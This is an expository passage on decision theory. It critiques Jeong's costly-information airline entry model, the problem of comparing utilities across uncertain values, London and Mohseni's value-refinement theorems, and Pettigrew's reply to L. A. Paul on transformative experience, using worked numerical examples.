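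The price of information, λ, cannot be estimated from the data. Jeong sets it to 1, arguing that multiplying profits and λ by the same number would not change anyone's decisions. This is true only if the hidden amount is multiplied by that number too, but Jeong also fixes its standard deviation at 1. By fixing both, Jeong assumes a particular price of information relative to how much there is to learn.

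On this basis, Jeong estimates that low-cost carriers acquired an average of 0.036 units of information per route and other airlines 0.054, and suggests that the difference reflects the low-cost carriers' focus on saving money. But with both parameters fixed, the amount a firm learns in equilibrium depends only on its probability of entry. A firm learns most when it is as likely to enter as not, and almost nothing when it is almost certain to enter or to stay out. The estimates therefore reflect how predictable entry was on each group's routes, not records of the airlines' research.

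Jeong also estimated profits under the usual assumption that firms know the hidden amount exactly:

| Effect on profit from entering | Low-cost, costly information | Low-cost, fully informed | Others, costly information | Others, fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport presence | 16.41 | 62.92 | 2.51 | 9.63 |
| Market size | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Rival's entry | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.20 | −0.33 |
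| Constant | −1.08 | −4.12 | −0.70 | −2.86 |

Most of the estimated effects are about four times as large if the analyst assumes that firms are fully informed. A poorly informed airline relies heavily on what it can see, so modest differences in profit are enough to explain why it prefers large markets. A fully informed airline would often depart from this pattern because of what it knew about particular routes, so an analyst who assumes full information needs much larger differences in profit to explain the same choices. The factor of four depends on the assumed price of information, λ, and would shrink towards one if λ were closer to 0.

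For the other airlines, competition from a low-cost carrier cancels out the benefit of about 8 percentage points of airport presence if we assume information is costly, but only about 3 points if we assume they are fully informed. So an analyst who wrongly assumed full information would understate how much competition matters relative to presence. For low-cost carriers, the effect of competition is too small to distinguish from zero under either assumption.

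The version with costly information fits the data better than the version with full information, with a log likelihood of −5,839 compared with −5,987 (higher is better). Some of this advantage may be artificial, because the costly-information formula includes a separate estimate of each firm's own probability of entry, which the full-information formula does not need. Jeong's method also assumes that firms buy exactly as much information as is worth buying, which the subjects in the school-choice experiments did not do.

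## Learning what one values instead of what the world is like

The airlines knew they wanted profit but did not know how many passengers a new route would attract. A person can also be unsure what they want. Lepinski and colleagues meant their model to cover both kinds of doubt, so players can ask about their own preferences as well as about reality. Both kinds of question work the same way in the model, but averaging payoffs over worlds requires an assumption that is usually harmless for doubts about facts and much less so for doubts about values.

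### A common scale

Many utility functions represent the same preferences. Multiplying all of a person's payoffs by 10, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change their choices, including choices between gambles. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit use different numbers for the same temperature.

Suppose a person thinks two sets of values are equally likely to be theirs. Under the first set, they prefer act x to act y by 1. Under the second, they prefer y to x by 1, so the acts are tied on average. Multiplying the second set's utilities by 10 doesn't change the preferences they represent, but it makes y better by 10 under that set and by 4.5 on average, so the person should now choose y.

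The scale also affects how much the person should pay to learn which world is real. Without the answer, they choose the act that is better in the world with more at stake. The answer helps only if the other world is real, so it is worth half of the smaller stake. That is 0.5 when both stakes are 1, and 0.05 when the second world's utilities are divided by 10. At a price of 0.1, the person should therefore buy the answer on the first scale but not on the second.

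Boutilier (2003) studied this problem in programs that make decisions for a user whose preferences they do not know exactly. Averaging over the user's possible utility functions can lead to different decisions depending on how the programmer represents each function. Similarly, Lepinski and colleagues mention in passing that replacing the worlds of a Socratic game with strategically equivalent ones can change the game as a whole. In the example of the friends who wanted to meet, each of the two worlds was equivalent to a zero-sum game, but their average was not.

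Uncertainty about facts rarely makes it hard to compare utilities across possible worlds. An oil company has one utility function for money, which covers both a profit of 10 million and a loss of 3 million, so we can infer how it weighs them from its choices between gambles. But if a player is unsure which of two utility functions it has, its choices within either possible world don't show how much a unit of utility in one is worth in the other.

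*Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?* (Chris_Leong, 2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a way to treat uncertainty about one's values as uncertainty about outcomes. Someone who discovered that apples were twice as valuable as they had thought could pretend to have received twice as many apples. Scott Garrabrant replied with an example in which this doesn't work. A person thinks it equally likely that a human life is worth the same as a chicken's and that it is worth a million times more. The average then depends on which life is used as the unit. If a human life counts as 1 unit under both hypotheses, a chicken's life is worth about half a unit on average, so a human is worth about two chickens. If a chicken's life counts as 1 unit under both, a human is worth about 500,000 chickens.

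Another member proposed asking how much money the person would pay to save a human life under each hypothesis. Garrabrant answered that this just holds the value of a dollar fixed instead of the value of a chicken. Stuart Armstrong pointed to a rule that sets the scale by what the person could achieve by pursuing one goal alone, but said he had found no satisfying answer in his own work on such rules. A rule that makes the best and worst outcomes equally far apart in every world would restore the tie between x and y, but it would also give a mild preference in one world the same weight as a desperate need in the other.

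The problem is manageable if only one thing is in doubt. A diner who has never tried a dish still knows how much they value their usual meal and the other things they could buy, so they can compare each possible opinion of the dish with these known values. Query costs in a Socratic game need a similar fixed reference. A player subtracts the same cost in every world, which makes sense only if that cost matters equally under every set of values the player might have.

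Moral doubts often leave no such fixed point. Some philosophers argue that a person torn between utilitarianism and Kant's ethics cannot rationally hedge between them, because the two theories' reasons have no common measure. Tarsney replies in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that some groups of moral theories share enough principles to be comparable. If two theories agreed on why human lives matter and how much, and disagreed only about chickens, it would be natural to hold the value of a human life fixed in Garrabrant's example. Theories with less in common would still need an exchange rate from somewhere else.

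### Two claims to one orange

London and Mohseni instead model learning about one's values as "value refinement", in which people describe their options in finer detail.

Their main example adapts one from the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. An arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and both claim it. Each can cooperate by dividing the orange or fight for all of it. They believe that whatever one gains the other loses, and that dividing is no better than fighting. But on reflection, the arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker mainly wants the rind, to flavour pastries. There are therefore two ways to divide the orange. Either the arborist gets the fruit and the baker the rind, or the reverse. If each initially expected both dividing and fighting to be worth 0, the first division might turn out to be worth 3 to each and the second −3.

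Both people have worked out more precisely what they already cared about, rather than adopting new values, and found that "half an orange" did not describe it well.

London and Mohseni represent this with a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which acts, states of the world and outcomes are all propositions with a probability and a value. Any proposition can be split into more specific ones, so a person can always describe an option in more detail.

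Their first theorem concerns one person. Let A be the person's best option at present, with value U. Reflection splits A into two versions, worth u₁ and u₂, and q is the probability that someone who chose A without specifying a version would end up with the first. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The present value of A equals the value the person expects it to have after reflection, so U is the average of q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂ over everything they might discover.
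- The person thinks that u₁ and u₂ may differ.
- Either version could result from choosing A, so q is neither 0 nor 1.

The first assumption excludes someone who expects reflection to lower their opinion of A, since they should have lowered it already. Given all three assumptions, the person's best option after reflection is worth more than U on average, because the larger of two different numbers is greater than a weighted average of them. This conclusion is stronger than Good's theorem, which allows the gain to be zero.

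### Learning more or choosing from more

London and Mohseni liken the gain to the value of an option, because the person can pick the better version instead of accepting a mixture. An invented example separates this benefit from the benefit of learning.

A person values a job at 5 and their next-best alternative at 4. The job is equally likely to turn out to be research or fundraising. On reflection, the person will find that research and fundraising are worth 8 and 6, 6 and 8, 4 and 2, or 2 and 4, with each case equally likely.

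| Expected payoff | The employer assigns the work | The person chooses the work |
|---|---|---|
| Without reflection | 5 | 5 |
| With reflection | 5.5 | 6 |

If the employer assigns the work, the person still gains 0.5 by reflecting, because they turn the job down when it averages only 3. This gain is the ordinary value of information. The other 0.5 comes from choosing the better kind of work, which the person can do only if they reflect and the employer lets them choose.

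In other cases, none of the gain comes from learning. Suppose the person is certain that research is worth 8 and fundraising 2, but has been thinking of the job as a single option worth 5. All three assumptions hold. Splitting the option raises its value from 5 to 8, although the person learns nothing new about their values. In a Socratic game, both kinds of work would be on the list of actions from the start, so the player would choose research immediately and gain nothing from reflection. London and Mohseni's guarantee of a strict gain therefore depends partly on comparing a person who has noticed their options with one who has not.

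It also depends on being able to choose between the versions. Buying a lottery ticket can be divided into buying a winning ticket and buying a losing one. These differ in value and both are possible, so the three assumptions hold again, but nobody can choose to buy the winning ticket. The theorem avoids this problem only by adding both versions to the list of available acts. It therefore applies to dividing an orange, where the parties control who gets the rind, but not to every finer description of an act.

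### When reflection has a price

London and Mohseni also consider repeated refinements that each cost the same amount. If each is expected to bring a smaller gain than the one before, and the gains shrink towards zero, the person should continue as long as the next gain covers the cost. For example, suppose the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and each refinement costs 0.3. The person should refine twice, for a net gain of 0.9. If each refinement cost more than 1, they should act immediately.

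London and Mohseni conclude that rational choice has two stages, refining one's values and then maximising. When refinement has a price, this is good advice only if the first stage is worth paying for. The stopping rule can also fail if the gains from successive refinements do not shrink. Suppose the first refinement is worth 0.1 and the second, which is possible only after the first, is worth 1. If each costs 0.3, the first is not worth buying by itself, but buying both brings a net gain of 0.5. Greedy buyers of information faced the same difficulty in the example of the two hidden coins.

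A person must also estimate how much they would gain from thinking about a choice before they have done that thinking. This may be easy for someone who has often been glad they waited a night before deciding. It is harder with an unfamiliar choice, where a good estimate may take as much thought as the choice itself.

### Avoiding the exchange rate

Refinement can sometimes make a common scale unnecessary. Suppose someone must decide whether to tell a friend that the friend's novel is bad. They care about honesty and kindness but do not know how to weigh one against the other:

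| Option | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 2 | 6 |
| Tell the friend | 8 | 2 |
| Tell the friend in a long private talk | 9 | 7 |
| Tell the friend in a quick remark at a party | 7 | −3 |

The last two rows are versions of the second row, and their averages match it. The private talk scores highest on both honesty and kindness, so the person can choose it without deciding how much honesty is worth a unit of kindness.

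London and Mohseni prove that reflection resolves such a dilemma with positive probability. But they assume that the person's beliefs allow for a range of outcomes in which one version is best on every value, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. The theorem does not establish how large the probability is. If the private talk scored only 5 for kindness, the person would still need an exchange rate between the two values.

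### Escaping a zero-sum game

London and Mohseni extend their argument to two-player zero-sum games. One player splits an action into two versions, each with the same expected payoffs as the original. Both players then learn what the versions are worth to each of them. London and Mohseni conclude that the players' total payoff in the best equilibrium rises above zero on average, unless the changes in their payoffs are perfectly opposed.

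In one game, two players each choose heads or tails. Player I wins 1 from Player II if the choices match and loses 1 if they do not, so both expect 0 in equilibrium. Player I then discovers two ways to play heads. Whatever Player II does, one gives Player I 1 more than before and the other gives 1 less, so Player I never uses the worse one. In the new equilibrium, Player I plays the better version of heads half the time, and Player II plays heads a quarter of the time.

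How this affects Player II depends on which version Player II prefers:

| | Player I | Player II | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both gain 1 from the same version | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Player II loses 1 when Player I gains 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the second row, the players have discovered a shared interest. In the third, the game is still zero-sum, so Player I gains only at Player II's expense. If the players know in advance that refinement must keep the game zero-sum, their total payoff can never rise, and London and Mohseni accept that their theorem does not apply. They regard chess and poker as games of this kind, but consider such strict opposition unusual in markets and diplomacy, where apparent conflicts may only reflect a coarse description of what each side wants.

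A higher total need not benefit both players. If the second and third rows are equally likely, the total rises by 0.5 on average, but Player I gets the entire increase.

The stated condition is also too weak to guarantee that the total rises. Suppose the choice of version gains or loses Player II 3 where it gains or loses Player I 1, and the players prefer the same version only a quarter of the time. Player I still expects 0.5. Player II gets 1.5 when they agree and −1.5 when they disagree, an average of −0.75. The total is therefore −0.25, lower than before refinement, even though the changes in the players' payoffs are not perfectly opposed.

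The proof in London and Mohseni's appendix uses assumptions that the theorem leaves out, including that the two players' changes in payoff are not negatively correlated. In this example, that means they agree at least half the time, and the total then does rise. So the players need a reason to think their interests are at least unrelated, which is a lot to expect of two people who believe they are in a zero-sum conflict.

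Both players must also learn the result and know that the other has learned it, as they do when the query is public. London and Mohseni acknowledge that the benefits may be smaller without this common knowledge.

Their last theorem is about bargaining, and it fits the orange example better. Nash's bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If the arborist and the baker can only cut the orange in half, each gets half of what they want. If they can divide the fruit and the rind separately, each gets everything they want, so both payoffs double. If both mainly wanted the rind, there would be much less to gain. London and Mohseni prove that both sides gain on average whenever they might value the parts differently.

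Their proof relies on the claim that neither side's payoff can fall when more deals become possible, which is not true of Nash's solution in general. Suppose the best available deal gives each side 0.75, and then a deal that gives them 1 and 0.7 becomes possible. Nash's solution picks the new deal because the product of its payoffs is larger (0.7 compared with about 0.56), so the second side's payoff falls by 0.05. The orange example is not affected, since both sides get everything they want.

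### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The person London and Mohseni describe must assign probabilities to what reflection might reveal. In her book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices make this impossible. Pettigrew (2014), in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, explains her argument with the example of Vegemite, a salty yeast spread. Someone who has never eaten Vegemite cannot know what it tastes like to them. How good an experience is often depends on what it is like, so they do not know the utility of eating it and cannot calculate whether they should. Paul thinks becoming a parent raises the same problem with much more at stake.

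Pettigrew replies that people can be uncertain about their own utilities in the same way as about anything else. He starts with a room in which a visitor will either receive £5 or lose £5. The visitor does not know the utility of entering, but can treat the two outcomes as two states of the world and assign each a probability. Vegemite is harder because the person cannot list all the tastes it might have. Pettigrew's solution is to sort the possibilities by their utility instead of their taste. The value of an act A is then

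V(A) = Σ u · P(the utility of A is u)

The person needs only the probability of each possible payoff, not a description of the experience behind it. In a Socratic game, "Vegemite is worth 10 to me" is true in some possible worlds and false in others.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, the utility of tasting Vegemite is −100, −50, 10, 20 or 30. With no other evidence, a person might consider these equally likely, which gives an average of −18. If not tasting it is worth 0, they should refuse. One can object that equal probabilities are arbitrary, because many more tastes might correspond to −50 than to −100. Pettigrew agrees, but points out that the same objection applies to guessing the colour of a hidden handkerchief, and nobody doubts that decision theory can handle that case.

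People usually have some evidence about whether they will like something new, such as what their friends say about Vegemite and the faces they make when they eat it. Paul doubts that such evidence is reliable for parenthood, since parents may feel pressure to say they are happy. Pettigrew answers that Bayesian methods can allow for this. Suppose a person thinks they have a 0.6 chance of being happy as a parent, and asks a parent whose experience they expect to match their own. If 95 percent of happy parents and 5 percent of unhappy ones say they are happy, a favourable answer raises the probability to about 0.97. If social pressure leads 70 percent of unhappy parents to say they are happy, the same answer still raises the probability, but only to about 0.67.

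Paul also asks whose experience should count. Someone who grew up eating Vegemite is a poor guide for a newcomer, and it is hard to say which parents are similar enough to a particular person. Pettigrew replies that a doctor has the same difficulty when deciding which earlier patients show how well a drug will work for a new patient.

Pettigrew's reply convincingly shows that a prior over utilities is possible, but it does not show that two sensible people would choose similar priors, and for a choice like parenthood the prior may determine the answer. The reply also requires a common scale for comparing utilities. To limit their range, Pettigrew says that Vegemite cannot be as bad as severe pain or as good as seeing a loved one happy. These comparisons work because a new taste does not change how much pain or a loved one's happiness matters to the person.

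Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what a person values, as parenthood may. Someone may now care more about time with friends than about time with a child they might have, and know that becoming a parent would reverse that order. Pettigrew accepts that such cases are a problem for standard decision theory, because it uses only the person's current utilities and ignores those of the future parent who will live with the decision. He proposes extending the theory to cover them. London and Mohseni set these cases aside because their theorems concern values that a person already holds and can specify more precisely.

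No query in a Socratic game can settle this kind of choice. The person may know both utility functions exactly and still not know how much weight to give each, or how to put them on the same scale. A trial, such as looking after a relative's child for a month, might show them what parenthood is like. But it might also begin to change what they value, whereas a query in a Socratic game leaves the payoffs unchanged.
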